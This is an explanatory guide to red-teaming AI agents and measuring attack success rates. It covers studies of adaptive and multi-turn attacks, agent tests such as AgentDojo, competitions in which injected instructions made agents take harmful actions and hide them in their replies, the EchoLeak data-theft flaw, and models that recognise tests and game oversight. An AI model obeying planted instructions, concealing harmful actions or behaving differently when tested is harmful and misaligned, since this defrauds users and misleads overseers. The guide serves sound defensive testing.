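An attacker who gets 15 tries will usually do better than one who gets a single try, even by luck alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates luck from learning. The researchers wrote 21 scenarios and ran 945 contests, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each playing both attacker and defender. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and remembered its earlier attempts. The defending model started afresh each round, as a service does when someone opens a new session.

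| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rates were still rising when the contests ended. Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher 15-round figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

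In three scenarios repeated to measure the effect of learning, an attacker that could not see its own history lost all 36 contests, while one that could see it won 13 of 36 with the same number of tries. Three scenarios is a small sample, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Sending 15 unrelated attacks therefore does not simulate an attacker who sends one, reads the reply and improves the attack.

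Average scores also hid large differences between tasks. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed a password it was supposed to protect 30 times, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a task where the attacker forged a reviewer's score, the attack succeeded 26 times against Gemini, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Opus. A company choosing a model for its invoice assistant would learn more from the forged-score task than from the average, because a false message from a supplier is a similar attack.

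The choice of attacking software also affects the result. Jain and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs with all three attacking models as with the best one alone, though this took three times as many contests. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their search program, *AutoDojo*, with four earlier ones, allowing each the same number of attempts against AI agents. With no defence, AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time and the best of the others 23.1%. Against a filter called DataFilter, the figures were 33.4% and 5.7%, so a tester using one of the older programs would have thought the filter worked quite well. A report on an automated test should therefore name the attacking software and its version, and state how many attempts it was allowed.

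### Long conversations

Many static test sets score a single reply to a single prompt, but real attackers can argue with a refusal, ask for a task in pieces or escalate slowly. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks.

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
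| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 looked almost as resistant as Claude Opus 4.5 to single-prompt attacks, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of the 15 models, although it failed on about a third of the single prompts. For eight of the models, the single-prompt and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its multi-turn rate.

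Cisco sells AI security products, and its researchers chose many of the prompts because they were known to work, so the scores don't estimate how often real users succeed. The models also ran without the instructions and filters that a finished product would have. The two tests used different attacks, so the gaps between their scores reflect more than conversation length. The individual scores will soon be out of date, but the models ranked differently in the two tests, so single-turn results are a poor basis for choosing a model.

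A longer conversation can also help the defender. Jain and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the defending model started fresh each round, but in 31.5% when it remembered the earlier rounds. A model that can see earlier strange requests has more reason to be suspicious of the next one. Attackers can choose to continue a conversation or start a new one, so testers should try both. For the invoice assistant, they could test some attacks that build up over weeks of correspondence and others that arrive as unrelated emails.

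### Testing agents by what they do

An agent can change a supplier's bank details and then write an ordinary reply, so testers who read only the reply would mark the test as passed. Testers also need to log every tool call and compare the accounts, the mailbox and the agent's memory before and after each attempted attack.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used environment for this kind of test. An agent works in a simulated setting, such as an office or a travel-booking service, where its tools may return text that an attacker has planted. The software checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Testers should record both results, because an attack is harder to achieve but more dangerous when the agent also completes the user's task. The user then has no reason to check what else the agent did.

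A simulated environment can reveal only the harms that its tools allow. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, added tasks with more serious consequences to AgentDojo, such as sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user is due to meet. The agent frequently followed the malicious instructions in all three new areas CAISI tried. If the copy of the invoice assistant had no tool for sending email, a test on it could not show that an attacker can use the assistant to defraud customers.

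The wording of the user's request also affects whether an attack succeeds. Ma and colleagues separated precise requests from "action-open" ones, in which the user leaves the choice of action to outside content. Their software succeeded 28% of the time overall, and 64% of the time on action-open tasks, against a filter that had stopped every static attack. When a clerk asks the assistant to do whatever a supplier's email says, a planted instruction looks just like the information the assistant was sent to find. A request to draft a payment for one numbered purchase order gives an attacker less opportunity. The testers should find out how clerks word their requests and use the same wording.

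They should also reset the environment between most attempts. Otherwise, a false note left by one attack could be the reason the next one succeeds. A separate series without resets can test whether an attack persists in the assistant's memory.

**Isolation.** A model under attack may run code or call tools in unexpected ways. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), keeps the model and the testing software outside the sandbox where tool calls run. The testing software sends each command into the sandbox, so nothing happens there unless Inspect starts it. UK AISI acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might in future try to attack Inspect itself.

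**Scoring.** Actions are usually easier to score than words, because testers can check whether their account number appears on the draft payment. Many testers use another model to judge words, but Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool these judges too. Simple text checks also make mistakes. The checks Jain and colleagues used could miss a protected password if the model repeated it while refusing. A person should read every serious successful attack and a sample of the apparent failures.

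An agent that does very little is easy to protect, so testers should run normal invoices alongside the malicious ones to check that the assistant still does its ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence, but only 39% with the PIGuard filter.

### Testing predictive models for evasion

To test the company's fraud-scoring model, testers start with false invoices that it catches and look for small changes that get them through. They can use the same two methods as an attacker, calculating a change from the model's parameters or finding one by trial and error. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) lists Microsoft's Counterfit and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox among the software for this work.

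Testers must alter the invoice only in ways a thief could. A thief can change the wording, the amount and the layout, but not the supplier's payment history in the company's records. Testers should also try crude changes such as cropping or blurring a scan, because real attackers have succeeded with them. The useful results are the share of false invoices that got through, how much each had to be changed and how many queries it took.

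### Five public tools

The five tools below are free and open source. Except for the PyRIT version, their release details come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which checked them on 9 November. The PyRIT version comes from the download page for Microsoft's *PyRIT*, as of early December.

| Tool | Owner | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Scans a model for many known kinds of weakness | Active; version 0.17.1, October 2026 |
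| PyRIT | Microsoft | Lets a security team build its own attacks, including multi-turn ones | Active; version 1.2.1, by early December 2026 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Tests a whole application, and can repeat the tests at every release | Active; version 0.125.1, October 2026 |
| AgentDojo | ETH Zurich | Tests agents against planted instructions in simulated workplaces | Slower; version 0.1.35, October 2025, with the last code change in June 2026 |
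| Inspect | UK AISI | Runs evaluations of models and agents, including ones the tester writes | Active; version 0.3.288, November 2026 |

**garak** is the easiest tool to start with. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) presents it as a first scan for a team that has just launched an internal chatbot. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* compares it to the network scanner nmap and says it combines fixed and adaptive attacks.

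**PyRIT** suits a team with programming skills. It grew out of scripts that Microsoft's red team began writing in 2022. It can generate variations of an attack and score the replies. According to Help Net Security's *PyRIT*, it automates the more tedious tasks but should not replace manual testing.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy the company behind **Promptfoo**, build the technology into its own platform for AI agents and continue the open-source project. The free version allows 10,000 red-team probes a month, according to Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*. A company whose assistant runs on an OpenAI model may want a second tool as well, so that its automated testing doesn't depend entirely on its model's supplier.

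**AgentDojo** is easy to misuse. Debenedetti and colleagues designed it so that researchers could add new tasks, attacks and defences. A tester who runs only its built-in attacks is using a static test set, and those attacks made several of the 12 defences look strong.

**Inspect** includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI. One is a version of AgentDojo that the US government's institute extended for a joint exercise with UK AISI, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*.

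Newer products automate much of the process. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode present an agent that takes a goal in plain English, chooses the attacks, runs them and writes the report. They say this cuts the work from weeks to hours. Most of the time saved is in setting up tests, and a company still has to decide which harms matter and check whether the findings are real.

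A clean scan means that the tool's scorer detected no success among the attacks the tester ran, in the form and number they ran them. If the tester scanned the bare model, the result does not cover the product's documents, tools and permissions. If the tool sent its attacks as typed questions, the scan did not test attacks delivered in a scanned invoice. The scorer may also have missed a successful attack, and an attacker may adapt where the tool did not. Nasr and colleagues say that the most an evaluation can do is try hard to break a defence and fail. A clean result from a half-hour scan is therefore much weaker evidence than one from two weeks of adaptive testing.

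As the LiteLLM attack showed, testing tools need the same care as any other package. They often hold the keys to the system under test, so testers should use keys that expire when the test ends.

### The order of the work

A sensible programme starts with the static test set because it is cheap. If old, public attacks still work, the developers can start fixing those weaknesses before the company pays experts to look for subtler ones. Human testers should then explore the system long enough to learn how it behaves and to decide exactly what counts as a success. The search software can then run overnight to look for attacks that achieve those goals. Afterwards, the testers check what it found and spend their remaining time on the goals for which it found no working attack.

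The testers of the invoice assistant have about ten working days left. They might spend half a day on a scan and two days exploring, mostly acting as a dishonest supplier. The search needs its own query budget because it keeps changing the invoice, while the plan's 150 attempts per attack measure how often a single invoice works. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the search software usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so a few hundred for each goal would be a reasonable start, with several separate runs because the results vary.

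Every attack that works should go into the company's static test set, ready for the next release. This set will be good at catching weaknesses that return, but it will lose much of its value if the provider changes the model. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences and found that they worked 67% of the time on the model they had originally beaten, but only 12% on the other two models. After a model change, the company could see most of its saved attacks fail and wrongly conclude that the new model was safer. It has to search for attacks again on the new model to find out whether it is safer.

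## Measuring how often attacks succeed

Once the testers of the invoice assistant have found attacks that work, the company will want to know how often those attacks succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts, under a stated definition of success. The result depends heavily on what the testers decide to count.

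Suppose testers write 20 doctored invoices and send each one to the test copy of the assistant 50 times. Ten of the 1,000 attempts put the testers' account number on a draft payment, and those ten used four of the invoices. The attack succeeded in 1% of attempts, with 20% of invoices, and for 100% of goals, since the testers had only one. All three figures are correct, so readers learn very little from a percentage unless the report states whether it counts attempts, invoices or goals.

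### What counts as an attempt, a success and an attacker

Researchers have compared success rates that measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by a team at Microsoft, re-examines a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two ways to jailbreak a Llama 2 model. The study scored the best of 392 responses to each harmful request for the first method, but only a single response for the second. With 392 tries, a request that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better.

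The Microsoft team also tested 160 requests from another study without any jailbreak, sending each one unchanged 50 times to a small Llama 2 model with the randomness of its answers set high. The judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored 88% with about as many tries, although with a different judge. Anyone who reports the best of 50 tries should therefore also report the success rate from repeating the plain request 50 times.

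Some of those "successes" were harmless. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without violating any reasonable interpretation of its provider's rules. The team judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

The invoice assistant's test plan defines success as getting the testers' account number onto a draft payment. A stricter definition would require the clerk to approve the payment, and a looser one would count any message that repeats that number. Each definition gives a different success rate from the same 1,000 attempts. The testers should write down their definition before they start, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose the one that gives the rate they would rather report.

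The rate also depends on the attacker. The same hidden instruction may fail in an invoice from a stranger but work in one from a real supplier, and adaptive attacks succeed far more often than static ones. The Microsoft team recommends specifying in advance the criteria for success, the attacker's possible goals, and the attacker's resources and knowledge. The measured rate then estimates the probability of success under those conditions only.

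### The chance of at least one success

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so if the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a doctored invoice fools the assistant 0.5% of the time, the chance grows as follows:

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
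|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 500 | 92% |

A thief is unlikely to send 500 doctored invoices to one company, but could easily send one to each of 500 companies that use the same AI assistant. Each company would face a 0.5% risk of its assistant being fooled, while the thief would have a 92% chance of fooling at least one. The maker of a widely used assistant therefore needs a much lower attack success rate than any single customer might accept.

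Real attempts are rarely independent, partly because attacks can differ widely in how often they work, which an average doesn't show. An average success rate of 20% could mean that every doctored invoice works one time in five, or that a fifth of them always work and the rest never do. After 50 tries with each invoice, the attacker would have succeeded with practically all of them in the first case, but only 20% in the second. The Microsoft team saw a milder version of this in its experiment. Changing the randomness settings left the success rate for a single response at about 20% over most of the range, but the rate over 49 responses rose considerably.

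Attackers who learn from their failures will succeed more often than the formula predicts. They may succeed less often if defenders react to earlier tries, for example if someone in accounts blocks a supplier after the third strange invoice. A more direct method is to run the attacking software several times from scratch, with 100 tries per run, and count the runs that contain at least one success. This requires more testing but does not assume that the tries are independent.

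### When no attack succeeds

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but they can't say it is zero. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

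This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. The plan's 150 attempts for each serious attack can rule out success rates above about 2%, while ruling out rates above 0.1% requires roughly 3,000 attempts.

The limit applies only to the attacks that the testers tried. If all 300 attempts used invoices with an instruction in the footer, the result doesn't measure how often an instruction in the covering email would succeed. If the software stores its answers and reuses them for identical documents, 300 copies of one invoice may amount to a single attempt.

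A measured rate above zero has a margin of error too. Ten successes in 1,000 independent attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the developers change something and the next 1,000 attempts produce five successes, the true rate may have fallen, but chance could easily explain the difference.

### Mistakes by automatic judges

A model's words are harder to score than its actions. For example, an outgoing email might paraphrase part of a confidential contract, and a model that judges such emails will sometimes misjudge them.

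Suppose that the testers try to extract a contract 1,000 times and succeed ten times. Their judge catches 95% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures, so it will flag 9 or 10 of the successes and about 20 of the 990 failures. Only a third of the roughly 29 flagged attempts are real successes, and the testers would report a rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 1%. Even a 2% false-alarm rate inflates the result this much because failures outnumber successes by 99 to 1.

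In general, if *a* is the true rate, *d* the share of real successes that the judge catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then on average

measured rate = *d* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Testers who know *d* and *f* can calculate the true success rate as *a* = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*). For the contract test, this is (0.0293 − 0.02) ÷ 0.93, which gives the correct 1%. But when successes are rare, a small error in *f* can greatly change the result. If the testers believed the false-alarm rate was 2.5% instead of 2%, the same calculation would give less than 0.5%.

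False alarms can also hide how well a repair worked. If the developers stopped nine of the ten attacks that really succeeded, the judge would still flag about 21 attempts, and the measured rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.1%.

The easiest remedy is for a person to read all 29 flagged attempts and discard the false alarms. Successful attacks that the judge missed are harder to find, because the testers might have to read 971 emails to find one leak. They can instead write some emails that leak the contract in different ways, give them to the judge, and count how many it flags.

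A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models' answers. A similar problem occurred in practice with Claude 2.1. Two commonly used kinds of judge often mistook one of its safe ways of responding for a harmful answer, but seldom made this mistake with other models. Anyone comparing models should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each model.

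### The 2025 agent competition

Public competitions have produced the largest collections of attack attempts on agents. The security company Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with UK AISI and several AI developers among its sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. The organisers hid the models' names. Automatic judges scored the entries first, and human experts could review appeals.

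The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. The paper's table puts the overall rate at 12.7%. The rates probably differ because Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions, and one session could contain several attempts. A reader who saw only one of these rates could misjudge how often the agents failed by a factor of almost four.

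Indirect prompt injection succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the conversation. The gap was widest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action, with success rates of 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so this was not a controlled comparison. The gap is still a good reason to concentrate on documents when testing a system like the invoice assistant, since most potential attackers can only send it mail.

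Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 attacks and replayed them against 19 models. A single query made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. Within ten queries, most models had failed in nearly all of them. These rates are far higher than 3.4% because the selection left out the attacks that had failed. They better indicate what an attacker could do with a collection of proven attacks than how often a typical attempt works. Bigger or more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

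### The 2026 competition and concealment

Gray Swan's next large competition on agents dealt only with indirect prompt injection. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. The second requirement was new, and it matters to anyone relying on human approval. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts over three weeks against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded.

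In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program compared the agent's tool calls or on-screen actions with the harmful action the attacker wanted. A language model then scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. The other nine scenarios used only one check.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting only attempts in which the model took the harmful action and its reply passed the concealment check. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those passed the check. Only about 24% of Opus's harmful actions passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is 17 times Opus's with the concealment requirement and about eight times without it.

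Which rate a company should use depends on what happens after the agent acts. The invoice assistant only drafts payments, so a clerk who reads an honest summary of a changed account number can still stop the theft. This makes the rate that counts only concealed harmful actions more relevant for payments. But the assistant sends mail without approval, so testers should count every harmful action there, because a contract sent to a thief is lost even if the assistant reports what it did.

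The measured success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack in as many chats as they liked and submit the best for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divided the 8,648 successes by 271,588 chats, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%. Neither is ideal, because using all chats counts every unsubmitted chat as a failure, while using only submissions leaves out most of the failures.

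The participants had advantages over a real attacker. They saw the conversation up to the point where the agent would read their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked vendors to switch off any filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to single-turn attacks. That seems right for attackers of similar skill, but a more persistent or better-equipped attacker could succeed more often.

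CAISI, the US government centre, helped design the study's analysis and published its own summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI stresses that participants beat every model at least once, but that the models differed sharply. It thinks such comparisons can help customers choose a model. Since CAISI worked on the study, its summary is not independent confirmation. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, though the organisers gave each participant a different set of false names for the models.

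CAISI also highlights how attacks transferred between models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Attacks carried over from a weaker model are therefore a poor test of a stronger one. Many attacks also failed when rerun on the same model they had originally beaten, which shows that a single trial is unreliable.

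### Rates for models from late 2026

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, which are their own reports on how they tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days apart in September. Both give results on a Gray Swan benchmark that replays about 1,800 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions.

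| Model | One attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that attempts are independent, and it gives too high a figure for Claude Fable 5. A rate of 0.6% per attempt would give 8.6% within 15 attempts, but the reported figure is 6.5%, probably because successes clustered in a few vulnerable scenarios.

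The two companies' results come from different test conditions. OpenAI reports results for a version of Astra with its safeguards on. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's prompt injection filters, but with other filters for requests about hacking and biology. When one of those other filters triggers, an older model answers instead, which happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. The missing injection filters should have made Anthropic's results worse, so they do not explain Fable 5.1's low rate of successful attacks. But the size of its lead over Astra isn't very meaningful, because the test compared different combinations of models and filters.

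The benchmark is also a static test set. To measure how well its models resist an adaptive attacker, Anthropic used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one did. All three models used "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

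| Model | Earlier version of Shade | Stronger version | Stronger version, with injection filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

The same document reports an attack success rate for Fable 5.1 of 0.1% on the static benchmark and 57% against the stronger attacker. The ranking of the models also depends on the attacker. Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier version of Shade, but much less safe against the stronger one. The filters cut Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 13% of attempts but protected only two more scenarios, so they would help a good deal against an attacker with one or two tries but hardly at all against one with 200.

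Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test. Gray Swan had trained it on the same 40 scenarios, and a real attacker would seldom know the target so well or get so many tries. These are fair reasons not to read 57% as a forecast. They don't make the 0.1% figure more reliable, because it comes from attacks that nobody adapted to Fable 5.1.

The test with the stronger attacker measured two models together. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered about 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit on Fable 5.1's attack success rate would be about 0.1%. But a filter decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and it may have passed the most dangerous ones to Opus 4.8. Customers would get answers from both models,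 so the combined rate is the one to use.

Settings can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Anthropic reports that some of Gray Swan's earlier results were labeled "without thinking" although the models had been thinking. The error occurred because the default had changed for newer models. A test record should therefore include the settings in force during the test as well as those the testers intended.

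A developer's own tests can give very different results from an outside benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an attack success rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's indirect injection tests. For Astra, OpenAI reports that defences held in 99.79% of queries, which means a success rate of 0.21%, about 18 times lower. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate fell only about threefold, from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. OpenAI generates its test attacks with a model called GPT-Red and uses the same approach to train its models to resist attacks, so its tests may resemble the training more closely than Gray Swan's do. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

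Before comparing two published rates, a buyer should check that both tests had the same:

- attacks, or attackers with the same skill, information and number of tries
- unit, such as attempts, sessions or scenarios
- definition of success, and a judge that is equally reliable on both models
- tools, instructions, filters and thinking settings
- distance from the models, meaning that nobody had developed the attacks against one of them or trained one of them to resist those attacks

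Few published pairs would pass all five checks, and the figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a replacement for Fable 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card. The company with the invoice assistant can use published rates to choose two or three models to try, but then has to attack each one inside its own product.

### Models that recognise a test

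An attack success rate is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Current models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for cases in which a model's written reasoning considers how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. In a more serious form, "oversight gaming", the model acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the test result less meaningful.

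Reading a model's reasoning will not reveal every case in which it recognises a test. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, and found signs that it recognised tests without any mention of this in its output. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can recognise tests.

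It is unclear whether recognizing a test raises or lowers the injection rates above, or by how much. A model that suspects a test may be more careful than usual, which would make the measured rate too low. It might also follow a planted instruction that it would otherwise refuse, because it assumes that the bank and the money are imaginary.

The testers of the invoice assistant can at least avoid making the test obvious. A supplier called "Test Supplier 1" and payments through "Dummy Bank" in the copy would give the model easy clues that it is being tested. Realistic names, plausible amounts and a steady flow of ordinary invoices would give it fewer. The testers can also measure the effect by running the same attacks with and without the obvious clues. If the attacks succeed more often without them, the rate measured with the clues was too low, and the true rate in daily use could be higher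 than either.

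## Fixing, retesting and disclosing what was found

Repairing a flaw in an AI system can take longer than finding it. The startup Aim Security spent about three months studying Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, and in January 2025 reported a serious flaw it named EchoLeak. Microsoft took about five months to fix it.

### EchoLeak, from report to repair

To exploit EchoLeak, an attacker only had to email someone whose employer used Copilot. The attacker could then obtain confidential material from the emails and files that Copilot could read for that person, who did not have to click on anything. The dates below come from Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), and the flaw's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

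| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim reports the flaw privately to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft reserves a public identification number for it and attempts a first fix |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems around the flaw, and deploys a repair on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft and Aim publish |

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side". Part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of flaw to them. Aim held back its research until the flaw was fixed. This protected Copilot's customers, but other companies with similar products heard nothing until June.

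Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected any customers, and the public record lists no known exploitation. Outsiders cannot check this, because the evidence would be in Microsoft's logs. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data from an AI system in commercial use. But Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products (*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, 2025). EchoLeak was new mainly because the victim did not have to click anything.

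### What a usable finding records

Suppose testers email the fictional invoice assistant from a stranger's address, and its reply quotes a marked sentence from another supplier's contract. They repeat the attack 150 times, and it succeeds six times. To fix the leak, the developers need to know much more than that prompt injection works.

*Reporting and Communication*, a chapter of a practitioners' handbook, recommends reporting the exact input, the model and its settings, the success rate over repeated attempts, and the unedited output. Its example is a jailbreak that succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, or 75%. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 51% to 91%, so a finding should give the numbers of successes and attempts as well as the percentage.

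| Item | Entry for the leak |
|---|---|
| Result | A reply to a stranger contained a marked sentence from another supplier's contract |
| System version | The releases of the assistant, the model and the standing instructions |
| Settings | Randomness, thinking mode, active filters, connected tools |
| Conditions | An unknown sender, no earlier correspondence, memory reset before each attempt |
| Tries and successes | 150 and 6 |
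| Evidence | The email, the reply and the log of tool calls |
| Harm | Anyone who can email the company may obtain its suppliers' prices |
| Part at fault | The search tool can open every contract, whoever is asking; the mail tool sends replies without approval |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. The model did obey an instruction in an email. The company can't change that behavior, but it can change both tools.

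According to NeuralTrust, OWASP's manual also calls for testers to pair each confirmed attack with a way to detect it. For the leak, this could be an alert whenever outgoing mail contains text from a contract with someone other than the recipient. Because the evidence includes a working attack, the company should limit access to the evidence and give managers a version without the email's text.

### Rating severity

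Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023) introduced severity classes for AI flaws, based mainly on what an attacker gains.

| What the attacker can do | Rating |
|---|---|
| Steal another user's data or take privileged actions for that user, without the user doing anything | Critical |
| The same, after the user clicks at least once | Important |
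| Influence the model's output, with no further security effect | Content-related issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |
| Poison a model whose decisions or output reach other users | Critical |
| Poison a model that affects only the attacker | Low |
| Copy a confidential model through its answers | Critical |
| Extract the system prompt | Not in scope |

Under these rules, the contract leak is Critical because the assistant sends the reply without anyone's approval. A doctored invoice that changes a draft payment would be only Important, since a clerk still has to approve the payment.

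OWASP's scoring system for agents, AIVSS, produces a number from 0 to 10. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March. An assessor first scores the flaw under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. The assessor then adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

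score = (CVSS + uplift) × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is theoretical. *M* is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

The leak has a CVSS score of 8.7 because an attacker can cause it over the internet, without an account or a user's help, and obtain confidential data. The assistant scores 1 on each of four factors because it acts without approval, takes direction from ordinary language, behaves unpredictably and keeps long-term memory. It scores 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context and its incomplete logs. It scores 0 on the other three because it doesn't switch identities, work with other agents or modify itself. These scores add up to an *F* of 5.5, so the uplift is 1.3 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 0.7. With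 no proven protection, the final score is 9.4. OWASP counts 9.0 and above as Critical, so the two schemes agree.

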